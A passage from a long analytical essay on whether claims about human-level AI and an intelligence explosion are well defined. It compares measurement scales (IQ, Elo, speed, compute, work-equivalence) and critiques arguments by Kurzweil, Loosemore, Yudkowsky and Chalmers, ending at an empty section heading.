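Even if everyone agreed on the adult, the tasks and the success rate, "human-level" would be a misleading name for a system that passed, because AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. Suppose the list has five tasks, and AI systems match the chosen adult at them in 2022, 2024, 2025, 2027 and 2034. AI then doesn't match the adult on the whole list until 2034. By that time it has had twelve years to improve further at the first task, and it may be far better at it than any human.

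In general, if S is the set of tasks on the list and $t_i$ is the date when AI first does task i well enough, the date of passing is

$$T_S=\max_{i\in S}t_i$$

so it depends entirely on the slowest task. (This assumes that systems don't lose old abilities as they gain new ones.) If someone adds a task that AI finds unusually hard, the date moves back, even if the task has little to do with why anyone cared about the date.

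Kurzweil welcomes this consequence. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he argues that a machine taking the Turing test will have to make itself seem less intelligent than it is. If it solved any mathematics problem instantly, for example, the judges would know it was a machine. He concludes that AI systems at this level will far surpass the best humans in most fields.

He may well be right, but that means AI would meet his standard late. If people wait until then to worry about very capable AI, a system could already be designing better computer chips than any engineer while still falling short of the standard because it can't tell jokes.

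### Growth above the pass mark

Clearer wording could fix most of these problems, but Kurzweil's standard, like Good's, would still be a threshold. It wouldn't distinguish between systems above that threshold, however large the explosion.

A commenter on Marcus's post treated this as part of what AGI means. The commenter objected to Kurzweil's distinction between ordinary AGI and a machine that equals the best poets, writing that AGI is surely something "you either achieve or you don't".

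Kurzweil's distinction is still useful because it adds a second pass mark above the one for an educated human. Adding more pass marks, such as for the best novelist or the best physicist, would give a coarse ranking. But the ranking would stop at the best humans, as Google DeepMind's ladder does.

Kurzweil uses a different measure for growth. In a March 2025 talk that *Ray Kurzweil* reproduces, his evidence of exponential progress is the amount of computation a dollar buys, which he puts at 75 quadrillion times its 1939 level. That is a real quantity with a true zero, but it measures hardware. His forecast that people will expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045 needs further argument, which a comparison with adults can't provide.

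### The wrong ability for the loop

On the typical-adult reading, passing the mark doesn't guarantee that the feedback loop can start, because most adults can't do AI research. This makes the lack of any scale above the mark a bigger problem. Loosemore argues that if the best system available were a general household servant, there would be "just growth as usual", because the depth and speed of human thinking would still limit the research.

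In the main argument of his 2005 book, Kurzweil distinguished passing the Turing test from starting a loop of self-improvement. He expected computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s. To start the loop, machines would have to be able to design and engineer technology as humans do, but much faster. They could then work on their own source code. The typical adult lacks this engineering ability, and a judge might not discover it in two hours of chat.

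A few pages later, Kurzweil blurs the distinction in an imaginary conversation. Charles Darwin remarks that machines more intelligent than people should be able to design their own next generation. Molly replies that people already use machines to design machines. Darwin answers that human designers still guide them, but that once machines are operating "at human levels", this "kind of closes the loop". Whether it does depends on which human level Kurzweil means.

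The table below compares three invented systems. The household helper runs a home as well as a typical adult and can handle ordinary office work, but it can't follow a research paper. The narrow AI researcher can do everything involved in designing, training and testing a better AI system, but is hopeless at planning a birthday party or calming an upset child. The last system has both sets of abilities and no others, so it can't, for example, diagnose a rare disease.

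| System | Does what a typical adult can | Does what any human can | Can do AI research without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household helper | Yes | No | No |
| Narrow AI researcher | No | No | Yes |
| Both combined | Yes | No | Yes |

The household helper and the narrow researcher show that passing the typical-adult standard is neither sufficient nor necessary for the loop. The formula for the date of passing leads to the same result. Let R be the set of tasks required to build better AI, and $T_R$ the date when AI can do all of them. R contains tasks that typical adults can't do, and the list of typical adult tasks contains many that have nothing to do with AI research. Since neither list includes the other, $T_R$ could come before or after $T_S$.

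If S is instead everything that any human can do, it includes all of R, because some humans do AI research. Then

$$R\subseteq S\quad\Rightarrow\quad T_R\le T_S$$

so an AI that passed would certainly be able to do the research. (Whether it could do it fast and cheaply enough to cause an explosion is another matter.) But now the pass mark may come much too late to be a useful warning. Every system in the table fails the any-human standard, including the two that could already keep the loop going by themselves.

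Loosemore excludes the household servant by reserving the phrase "the first real AGI" for a system that can compete with the best human intellects and understand its own design. It's fine to choose a definition that fits the argument, but this one makes the step from AGI to AI research true by definition, and we can no longer use a forecast of when AI will match a typical adult to estimate when an explosion might begin.

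One could object that the household helper is closer to the loop than the table suggests. Adults can learn, and some who know nothing about AI today could become good researchers with enough training. Machines could also share what they know very quickly, an advantage Kurzweil stresses. If one household helper became a capable researcher, every copy could soon have the same skill.

This is a good objection to the view that typical adult ability has little to do with an explosion, but it doesn't show that such ability is sufficient. Nobody knows what share of adults could learn to do original AI research, however long they studied, and the helper might be worse than an adult at learning unfamiliar subjects. If the standard explicitly required an adult's capacity to learn, meeting it would make the loop considerably more likely but wouldn't guarantee it.

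Someone might doubt that the narrow researcher is possible. Much of AI research consists of reading, writing programs, running experiments and interpreting the results, and a system can do all this without knowing how to comfort a child. But researchers also have to remember for months what they have tried, notice when a result is too good to be true and judge which problems are worth the effort. These are fairly general abilities. A system without them would be a research assistant, and people would still have to direct the work.

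AI research may well require many of the abilities that make adults generally capable, but it would be surprising if it required all of them. A system could therefore do AI research and still fail Kurzweil's standard, because lacking one irrelevant ability is enough to fall short of "everything a typical adult can do". Such a system might even build a successor that has the missing abilities, in which case AGI would be a product of the intelligence explosion rather than its starting point.

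### Was the standard only meant to date a milestone?

A defender of Kurzweil could reply that he was trying to predict when AI would reach a milestone, so it is unfair to blame him for not describing an explosion. His October 2024 interview supports this. When Diamandis asked whether he expected an intelligence explosion, with self-improving AI leading to a hard takeoff, Kurzweil said no. He expects exponential progress, which he said would seem similar because it keeps getting faster.

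This reply answers the complaint about growth, at least as a complaint against Kurzweil. A forecast with a date only needs a threshold. Someone who predicts that a child will be tall enough for a fairground ride by her tenth birthday doesn't have to say how tall she will be at twenty. A milestone can also matter for reasons that have little to do with AI research. An employer or a trade union might care far more about when AI can do what ordinary adults do than when it can do what AI researchers do.

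But a forecast with a date needs a fixed standard. Suppose that at the end of 2029 the best AI system can match any educated adult at ordinary mental work, but still writes worse poems than the best poets and can't repair a boiler. Kurzweil would have been right by the definition in his email and wrong by what he seems to have told Diamandis four months later. A forecaster's measured accuracy also depends on the choices made by whoever grades the predictions. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that in 2010 Kurzweil put the accuracy of his own forecasts at 86%, while some independent estimates were much lower.

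The bet with Kapor is the best version of the forecast in this respect, because the two men settled the procedure in advance and left the verdict to judges. Even so, a committee picks the three people the computer must match, and the rules don't require them to have any particular education. More importantly, the bet can date only a computer's ability to pass for a person in long text conversations. Winning wouldn't show that the computer can do everything an adult can do, or that it can build a better computer.

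The reply doesn't help people who use Kurzweil's milestone as the starting date of an intelligence explosion. They need a threshold for the work that drives the feedback loop, such as whether AI systems can do everything a leading AI company's research staff do. That threshold is no harder to understand than "everything a typical adult can do", and it doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

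## What would "twice as intelligent" mean?

A good threshold for AI research would help to date the start of an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't measure the explosion's size. Many people describe the size with ratios, predicting that a machine will be ten times as intelligent as a person or that human intelligence will grow a millionfold. Critics reply that nobody has explained what even "twice as intelligent" would mean.

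Scientists once had much the same argument about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensations. Its test case was a scale that classed some tones as twice as loud as others, and after seven years its nineteen members still disagreed. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had co-written the book that presented the scale, thought they were disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". He tried to settle the matter in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) by distinguishing several kinds of scale.

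### What each kind of scale allows

Stevens classifies a scale by the ways someone could change all its numbers and still use it for the same purposes. The more of these changes a scale allows, the less we can learn from its numbers.

| Scale | Harmless changes | Strongest statement it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any that keep the order | A is more than B | hardness of minerals |
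| Interval | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | the gap between A and B is twice the gap between C and D | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive constant | A is twice B | length |

(He also includes a nominal scale, whose numbers are only labels, like those on footballers' shirts.)

An ordinal scale is an ordering with numbers attached. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, adds equal steps but has no true zero. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the ratio depends on where the scale puts its zero. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 isn't twice 50. But a rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 20°C to 25°C on either scale, since in Fahrenheit the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees.

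"More intelligent than" needs only an ordering. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) gives the example that Albert Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler. This is clearly true, even if there is no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. "AI improved more this year than last year" compares two gaps, so it needs at least an interval scale, and "twice as intelligent" needs a ratio scale.

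Stevens didn't think psychologists had a ratio scale for intelligence. He wrote that they usefully assess it on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and that they have no need to decide what zero intelligence would be. Such scales are fine for comparing people, but not for ratios such as "twice as intelligent".

Statisticians have criticised Stevens's classification. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that software designers use it to guide data analysis while ignoring decades of progress in statistics. The argument about ratios doesn't depend on this dispute, because if harmlessly renumbering the scale turns "twice" into "one and a third times", then "twice" didn't describe the things being measured.

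### IQ

An IQ of 200 sounds like twice an IQ of 100. In the traditional procedure, though, testers give the same test to many people, rank them by their scores and convert each rank into a position on a bell curve. The final number is

$$\text{IQ}=100+15z$$

where z is how many standard deviations the person is above the average. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread. About two thirds of people lie within one of the average.) Both the 100 and the 15 are conventions. If testers had picked 500 and 100 instead, the average person would score 500 and the person with an IQ of 200 would score about 1,167, which is 2.3 times as much. If they had picked 0 and 1, the average person would score 0, and everybody above average would be infinitely more intelligent than that.

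An IQ of 200 also doesn't correspond to any rank that testers could observe. It is 6.67 standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve about one person in 76 billion would score that high. The number of people alive is roughly a ninth of that. An AI system that outscored everybody would have no rank among people either.

Even the steps between IQ scores may not be equal. Going from 85 to 100 takes a person past 34% of the population, while going from 130 to 145 takes them past about 2%, yet both steps are 15 points. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay about measuring AI, says the two steps are equal only by definition, because the testers chose the bell curve. (Many modern tests use a statistical model of how ability and difficulty affect the chance of a correct answer instead of ranking people, but then the spacing depends on the shape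 of the curve the model assumes.) Stevens seems to have had doubts too. In a 1959 table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, he listed standard scores, which include IQ, as an interval scale with a question mark.

### Twice as good at chess

Chess is more promising, because players keep meeting each other and somebody records the results. Most serious players have an Elo rating, a number that rises when they do better than expected and falls when they do worse. Behind it is a simple model of competition named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each player has a positive strength s, and when A plays B, A's expected share of the points is

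$$E_A=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. If A is twice as strong as B, A should get two points for every one of B's. Strength in this sense has a true zero, which is the strength of a player who always loses. Multiplying all the strengths by ten changes no prediction, so strength is measured on a ratio scale.

Elo ratings are the logarithms of these strengths, stretched by a factor of 400 and shifted by a constant c that someone has to choose:

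$$R=400\log_{10}s+c\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{s_A}{s_B}=10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}$$

Only the difference between two ratings affects the prediction.

| Rating gap | Ratio of strengths | Stronger player's share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A strong master rated 2400 has twice the rating of a casual player rated 1200, but is a thousand times as strong. The casual player also has twice the rating of a player rated 600, but is only about 32 times as strong. If the chess authorities added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the master would no longer have twice the casual player's rating, but would still be a thousand times as strong.

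Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post in a series that doubts the intelligence explosion, argues that the Elo rating is the natural measure of skill at chess. Its evidence is that chess officials adopted the rating long before anyone was arguing about AI, and that the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. This shows that equal rating gaps are convenient, since a player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64% at every level, but not that they represent equal amounts of skill. One reader objected that the only real information is who is better than whom, so any numbers are arbitrary. That goes too far, because how often the better player wins is also real information, and it gives the ratio of strengths its meaning.

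Even so, the ratio depends partly on the rules of the game. Suppose Alice is twice as strong as Bob and they never draw, so she wins two games in three. If they play best-of-three matches instead, she wins 20 matches out of every 27, and her odds rise from 2 to 1 to nearly 3 to 1, although neither of them has got better at chess. The essay on measuring AI makes a similar comparison between sports. The stronger player wins tennis matches more reliably than the stronger team wins football matches, so a modest advantage in skill can produce a large ratio of strengths in tennis and a small one in football.

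The ratio can also grow enormous for a reason that seems narrower than intelligence. The best chess programs now essentially never lose to a human, but people might hesitate to call them a million times better, because much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake. At the top of the scale, the ratio can instead be small. Princeton CITP cites research by the computer scientist Ken Regan which suggests that perfect play would earn a rating of about 3600, when the best established program stood at about 3400. If that is right, a player who always chose the best move would have been only about three times as strong as the program.

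So "twice as good at chess" has at least two clear meanings. For a player rated 1200, one requires 120 extra points and the other requires 1,200. Once someone specifies which meaning they intend, their claim can be true or false. But most intellectual work isn't a contest between two players, so people have to find a ratio elsewhere.

### Speed

Speed is measured on a ratio scale, so "twice as fast" has a clear meaning. If two students give the same answers to their maths homework and one finishes in half the time, she is twice as fast. An AI company can often double a model's speed by running it on more hardware, but few people would say this makes the model twice as intelligent.

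Marcus Hutter, who helped to devise the formula for intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, uses a thought experiment to separate speed from intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If engineers doubled the speed of the whole simulation, including its inhabitants, weather and clocks, nobody inside could tell. The inhabitants would have the same arguments and make the same discoveries after the same number of their own years. Someone watching from outside would see everything happen twice as fast, but no inhabitant would have become better at solving anything. If the inhabitants could see the real world, the people there would appear to slow down but would not seem any less intelligent.

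The result changes if the engineers speed up only the inhabitant or only the world. An inhabitant who thinks faster while the world stays the same can reflect for longer on each observation and should make better decisions. If the world speeds up and the inhabitant doesn't, she gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. Hutter suspects that both advantages have limits, because there is only so much anyone can work out from a few facts or absorb from many. He concludes that it is hard to clearly separate speed from intelligence.

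An AI system that thought a thousand times as fast as a human researcher would probably fall between these cases. It could write and check its own programs very quickly, but an experiment that takes a month of computing time would still take a month. Loosemore explains his estimate of a thousandfold explosion in terms of the rate of research, so the estimate depends on how much else speeds up along with the researcher.

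Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both give the same output for every input, but doesn't give a firm answer. The faster program can do things the slower one can't if the task has a deadline, but otherwise the slower one eventually does everything the faster one does. Hutter also observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster.

### More copies

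A company that has one AI system can run two copies of it, and then it has twice as many systems. It doesn't necessarily have twice the results. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* borrows an assumption from economics about researchers who work at the same time. They duplicate one another's work and need to coordinate, so that the output of n researchers is proportional to

$$n^{\lambda}\qquad\text{with }\lambda\leq 1$$

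If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is ½, they produce only about 1.4 times as much, and it takes four researchers to double the output of one.

Copies of a single AI system could duplicate each other's work more than people do. If a chess program always picks the same move in the same position, a committee of a thousand copies would play exactly as well as one copy. Copies are more useful when they can work on different things, as a thousand programmers can write different parts of a large program.

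Hutter considers what would happen if all the extra computing power in his simulated world went into adding inhabitants. No individual would become more intelligent. The society as a whole might, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar distinction about models in which AI labour is the number of computers multiplied by how efficiently AI uses them. It calls a rapid rise in that product a "labour explosion" and says that an intelligence explosion would still need to be modelled.

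### Computing power

Kurzweil's millionfold figure comes from computing power. In the introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he writes that people will merge with AI and add "millions of times the computational power" that biology gave them, which will expand their intelligence to a degree that is hard to comprehend. The book's jacket describes this as "enhancing our intelligence a millionfold". The two statements mean the same thing only if intelligence is proportional to computing power.

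A puzzle posted in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, a post for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, shows what is wrong with that assumption. It involves three computers whose power differs by a known factor. Is the second twice as smart as the first because it can calculate twice as many square roots in the same time? Or is it smarter by a fixed amount, because it can predict the weather a certain number of days further ahead, or the shape of a protein with a certain number of additional amino acids?

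To see how far apart these answers are, suppose each computer is about a thousand times as powerful as the one before. Suppose also that they predict a protein's shape by trying every possibility, and that each extra building block doubles the number of possibilities. Then a thousandfold increase in power buys about ten more blocks, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. If the first computer can handle 30 blocks in a day, the results are as follows:

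| | Computing power | Square roots per day | Longest protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| First computer | 1 | 1 | 30 blocks |
| Second computer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 blocks |
| Third computer | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 blocks |

The first two columns are relative to the first computer. The third computer is a million times as good as the first at square roots but only 1.7 times as good at proteins, and both figures are accurate. Multiplying computing power by a billion instead of a million would extend the longest protein from 50 blocks to 60.

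A better method could change the third column completely. AlphaFold doesn't try every shape, and it handles proteins that no amount of blind searching could solve. This is another reason not to treat computing power as intelligence, since two systems with the same hardware can differ greatly in what they can do.

Real chess programs have behaved more like the protein column. Princeton CITP's preceding post shows their ratings rising in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power doubled about every 18 months. They gained about 50 points a year, or 75 points per doubling. At that rate, a millionfold increase in computing power, or about 20 doublings, would go with a gain of 1,500 points, which is roughly a 5,600-fold gain in strength. A billionfold increase would go with 2,250 points, or roughly 420,000-fold. This rough calculation overstates the effect of hardware,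 because programmers were improving their methods during the same years, and it ignores the limit set by perfect play. But it gives three very different figures for the same improvement, in computing power, rating points and strength, and none of them is obviously the increase in intelligence.

### Tasks solved

Counting solved tasks seems closer to ability, since it measures results. Suppose one student answers 6 out of 10 questions correctly and another answers 4, so the first student's score is 1.5 times the second's. If the teacher adds ten easy questions that both students get right, the scores become 16 and 14. The ratio falls to about 1.14, even though the students are the same and the test is arguably no worse.

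One could apply the method used for chess by treating each question as an opponent. The first student beats the questions at odds of 6 to 4 and the second at odds of 4 to 6. Dividing the first odds by the second makes the first student 2.25 times as strong. But this measures only strength at answering this test's questions, which could be related to strength at mathematics in many different ways.

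Counting errors gives another answer again. A system that labels 99% of images correctly gets only about 1% more of them right than a system that labels 98% correctly, but it makes half as many mistakes. For a self-driving car, the number of mistakes is probably what matters. For an AI system that searches for new drugs, a single success in a hundred attempts might be extremely valuable, and halving its failures might matter much less. The right way to count depends on the job. (Time horizons and capability indices are more elaborate attempts to turn results on tasks into a single number.)

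### Research output

An intelligence explosion is supposed to be driven by research, so perhaps a system is twice as intelligent if it makes twice as many discoveries in a year. This measure has a true zero, and it is what an AI company would care about. But someone has to decide how many minor results are worth one major result. Output also depends on things outside the researcher, such as budget and equipment, so a biologist who moves to a laboratory with twice as many microscopes may publish more without becoming more intelligent.

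A system's research output also depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Models of research often assume that good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses such models. If ideas do get harder to find, a system whose abilities never changed would slowly produce less, so one that kept its output constant for ten years might have become much more capable.

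Rewards can exaggerate small differences, too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses the example of the footballer Zinedine Zidane. He didn't run ten times as fast as an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times as hard, but the best players can win many times as many championships and earn many times as much money. One explanation is that being slightly better can be enough to win a championship. Science sometimes works the same way, since the credit for a discovery goes mainly to the team that gets there first. A laboratory that was always a week ahead of its rival could get nearly all the credit, and a measure based on credit would make its scientists look far more intelligent than the rival's.

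### The work of two

A better way to define the ratio is to count how many copies of one system it would take to replace the other. For a given job and deadline, system X is twice as intelligent as system Y if X does the job exactly as well as two copies of Y working together.

People can establish weight in the same way. A stone weighs two kilograms if it balances two one-kilogram weights on a pair of scales, and nobody needs a theory of gravity to check. One member of the loudness committee argued that numerical laws of sensation were meaningless unless someone could say what adding sensations meant. Stevens replied that a ratio scale doesn't require physical addition, and that listeners can judge directly that one tone is twice as loud as another. A human judge couldn't compare two systems this way if their work was far beyond human understanding. But the exchange definition meets even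 the committee member's stricter requirement, because an employer can add workers.

The definition suits many kinds of work. If one new AI system processes as many invoices in a day as two old ones together, with no more errors, then it does the work of two. That claim is meaningful even if philosophers haven't agreed on what intelligence is.

The figure will vary from job to job. A system might replace fifty proofreaders but only two lawyers, and combining these into a single ratio would again require weights. The figures also might not multiply. Suppose X does the work of two Ys, and Y does the work of two Zs. X does the work of four Zs only if doubling a team has the same effect at every size. Say that going from one worker to two raises output by 80%, but going from two to four raises it by only 50% because larger teams spend more time in meetings. Then Y produces 1.8 times as much as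 a single Z, and X produces 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 times as much. Four Zs together produce only 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 times as much, so X does the work of more than four Zs. Length doesn't have this problem, because two rods that are each twice as long as a third are always four times as long as it when laid end to end.

The most serious problem comes from tasks that can't be shared. Two people can carry a sofa that neither could carry alone, but a thousand people who can each high-jump at most 1.5 metres can't clear 2 metres by jumping together. Some intellectual problems may be like the high jump. The essay on measuring AI asks how long the average physicist of 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. It isn't obvious that such a physicist would ever have discovered it, or that adding more average physicists would have helped.

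A defender of the exchange definition could reply that large numbers can make up for a low individual chance of success. If each physicist had even a one in a million chance of finding the theory independently, about 700,000 of them would have had an even chance of finding it between them. Einstein would then have been worth a very large but finite number of average physicists. This is a fair reply for problems where a lucky guess is possible and people can recognise a correct answer. It works less well where a solution needs a long series of insights that must all occur to one person, or where the physicists would also have produced almost 700,000 wrong theories and none of them could tell which one was right. And for some pairs of minds, such as dogs and humans, the chance really is zero, so no number of dogs, however fast or well organised, would ever prove that there are infinitely many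 prime numbers.

In such cases, n is infinite or undefined. If no number of dogs can match either a good mathematician or a superhuman AI, measuring both in dogs can't show which is better. Someone could switch to a cleverer unit, such as the good mathematician, but a later AI system might solve problems that no number of good mathematicians could, and the unit would have to change again.

An AI company could therefore find that its new model wrote as much routine software as a thousand copies of the old one, and also proved a theorem that no number of old copies could have proved. The company could express the improvement in writing software as a ratio, but it could conclude from the theorem only that the new model was better.

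## Does the argument work without a definition?

Several defenders of the intelligence explosion argument admit they have no ratio scale of intelligence. They think the argument works without one, and some think it doesn't need a definition of intelligence at all.

### Common sense

Loosemore and his co-author, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, rely on an everyday understanding of intelligence. They say the explosion could create AI systems as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or cockroaches, but they decline to specify how large that gap is.

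People can understand the claim that an AI is "far beyond" humans without a numerical measure of intelligence. A mouse can't learn to read or to plan a harvest, however long someone trains it. So "far beyond" could mean that one mind does a great deal of intellectual work that the other could never learn to do. By that standard, an AI would be far beyond humans if it regularly solved problems that no human could solve after a lifetime of study.

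But Loosemore and Goertzel also use numbers. They write 1H for the human level of intelligence, discuss a rise to 100H or 1,000H, and contrast a first AGI that takes five years to "double" its intelligence with one that takes two months. By the end of the essay, they are in effect defining an explosion as an increase of 100 or 1,000 times in the speed of thought, and perhaps in its depth too. They also rely on speed to answer objections. If AI software proved too complex for an AI to improve, they argue, the AI could develop faster hardware instead. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and Loosemore and Goertzel think signals in silicon and copper could travel at least 1,000 times as fast.

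"A thousand times as fast" is clear, but the essay doesn't connect it with the gap between people and mice. A mouse brain that ran a thousand times as fast would still be a mouse brain, so a large ratio of speeds may not amount to that kind of gap. Loosemore and Goertzel give a number for speed but not for intelligence, and "1,000H" makes the two claims look the same. They also think no analysis could yet yield sensible conclusions about a millionfold or trillionfold increase in intelligence. Without a unit, it's hard to see why conclusions about a thousandfold increase would be any more sensible.

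### Work that comes before the definition

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, wrote in *What is AGI?* (2013) that one of the most common objections he heard was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too ill-defined to say much about. He replied that people often do useful work on things, such as numbers and self-driving cars, before they can define them precisely. His working definition of general intelligence was a capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", or roughly, achieving goals in many areas without wasting resources.

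He also listed four possible tests for AGI: fooling half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that included sound and pictures, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree, and doing economically important jobs. He leaned towards the last, but expected to pick a new definition within 20 years.

He is right that research can begin without a definition. People counted sheep for thousands of years before mathematicians defined "number". But any two shepherds who carefully counted the same flock would get the same answer, and AI researchers have no way of measuring general intelligence that produces such agreement.

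Muehlhauser's own history of computer chess shows that a rough understanding of intelligence can be good enough for building a program and still mislead researchers about how much they will have achieved. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1976 I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people very close to machine ultraintelligence. Machines passed the best human players in the 1990s, but AGI didn't follow.

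### Two centuries of thermometers

Temperature is a better precedent than number, because scientists studied it for about two centuries before they had a scale grounded in theory. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People first judged temperature by their own sense of hot and cold. In the seventeenth century they built thermoscopes, glass tubes in which air or liquid expanded as it warmed. A thermoscope without a standard scale could show that one day was warmer than another, but not by how much. To get numbers, investigators needed fixed points, but they found that even the temperature of boiling water varied with the air pressure and the vessel. They also had to divide the scale between the fixed points. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agreed at freezing and boiling disagreed by several degrees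 in between, and investigators would have needed to know the true temperature already to find out which liquid expanded evenly.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way around this circle. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, and rejected the types that didn't. Air thermometers agreed well, but the readings of mercury thermometers at high temperatures depended on the kind of glass. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale based on the theory of heat engines instead of any particular substance. In the 1850s he revised it into a scale with a true zero, which gave "twice as hot" a meaning. Each imperfect standard helped scientists build a better one, which they could then use to correct the earlier one.

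This history helps people who want to discuss an intelligence explosion without a scale. In 1700 it was already meaningful and true to say that a furnace is far hotter than a cellar. Claims about the pace of warming were less reliable. Alcohol expands more per degree when it's warm, so a pan of water that warmed steadily by a mercury thermometer would have warmed faster and faster by an alcohol one. Claims about extremes were the least reliable. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kilns too hot for mercury by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, then converted the results to degrees Fahrenheit. His figures put the melting point of gold at 5,237 degrees, when it is really 1,948. He was right that his kilns were far hotter than boiling water, but badly wrong about how much. People who extend human intelligence tests to superhuman machines could easily make the same kind of mistake.

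Temperature also had an advantage that intelligence may lack. When two objects touch, heat flows from the hotter one to the colder one, and if two objects are each in balance with a third, they are in balance with each other. This puts objects in the same order whichever thermometer people use. Nothing similar is known for intelligence. Different tests rank the leading AI models differently, so the tests would fail Regnault's check, and the choice between them depends partly on what someone wants a model for. Scientists who compared thermometers were right that there was one quantity to find, but AI researchers who compare tests may find several that further work could not reduce to one.

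### Pointing to examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of MIRI, defines his terms by pointing to examples. His examples of growing mental ability include the evolution of humans from earlier hominids. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) then asks what return an AI gets from investing mental work in improving its own mind. *New report*, the post that announced the paper, describes the issue as whether the process will "die out or blow up".

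Yudkowsky introduces the idea of an intelligence explosion with the first nuclear reactor, though he doesn't claim that the two would be alike. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. Let k be the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. When Enrico Fermi's team started the pile in Chicago in December 1942, k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The team let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for a roughly 16,000-fold increase. With the same k, the number could have doubled every tenth of a second if the reaction hadn't depended on a small share of neutrons that are released late.

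He describes three possibilities for AI. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. For instance, if an amount of work w returned only log₁₀(w), 1,000 units of work would return 3 units, and investing those 3 as well would raise the return only to about 3.001. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually, and if it is well above 1, there is an explosion.

To say whether improvements to an AI will die out or blow up, someone has to be able to compare the size of each improvement with the one it leads to. Physicists could work out k for a nuclear chain reaction because they could count neutrons, and a neutron in one generation is the same sort of thing as a neutron in the last.

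Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution has this problem too. He points out that it didn't take evolution ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. He infers that mental gains didn't become exponentially harder. This follows only if the later gain was not much smaller than the earlier one. He can fairly reply that the later gain was large by any sensible standard, because it led to science and cities. That is a good reply for a single comparison between two very different species, but it doesn't show how to compare successive versions of an AI.

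### Chalmers's argument

The most careful version of the argument comes from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
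3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes there are no defeaters, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Examples of defeaters include a nuclear war and a decision not to build such systems.

Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it faster. His step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, whereas writing a learning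 program is, because programmers can usually improve the program.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is a more exact form of Good's argument. Suppose AI₁, the first AI+, is more intelligent than its creator by δ. Chalmers argues that AI₁ can build an AI₂ that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, that AI₂ can build AI₃, and so on until one of them is an AI++.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can continue forever and still approach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a 2012 response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers pointed out that he had required every step to be at least a fixed amount, δ. That requirement needs a justification, and Chalmers offers the proportionality thesis: if one system is more intelligent than another, it is also proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

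In his reply, Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the key issue. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the improvements instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind.

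### An explosion without intelligence

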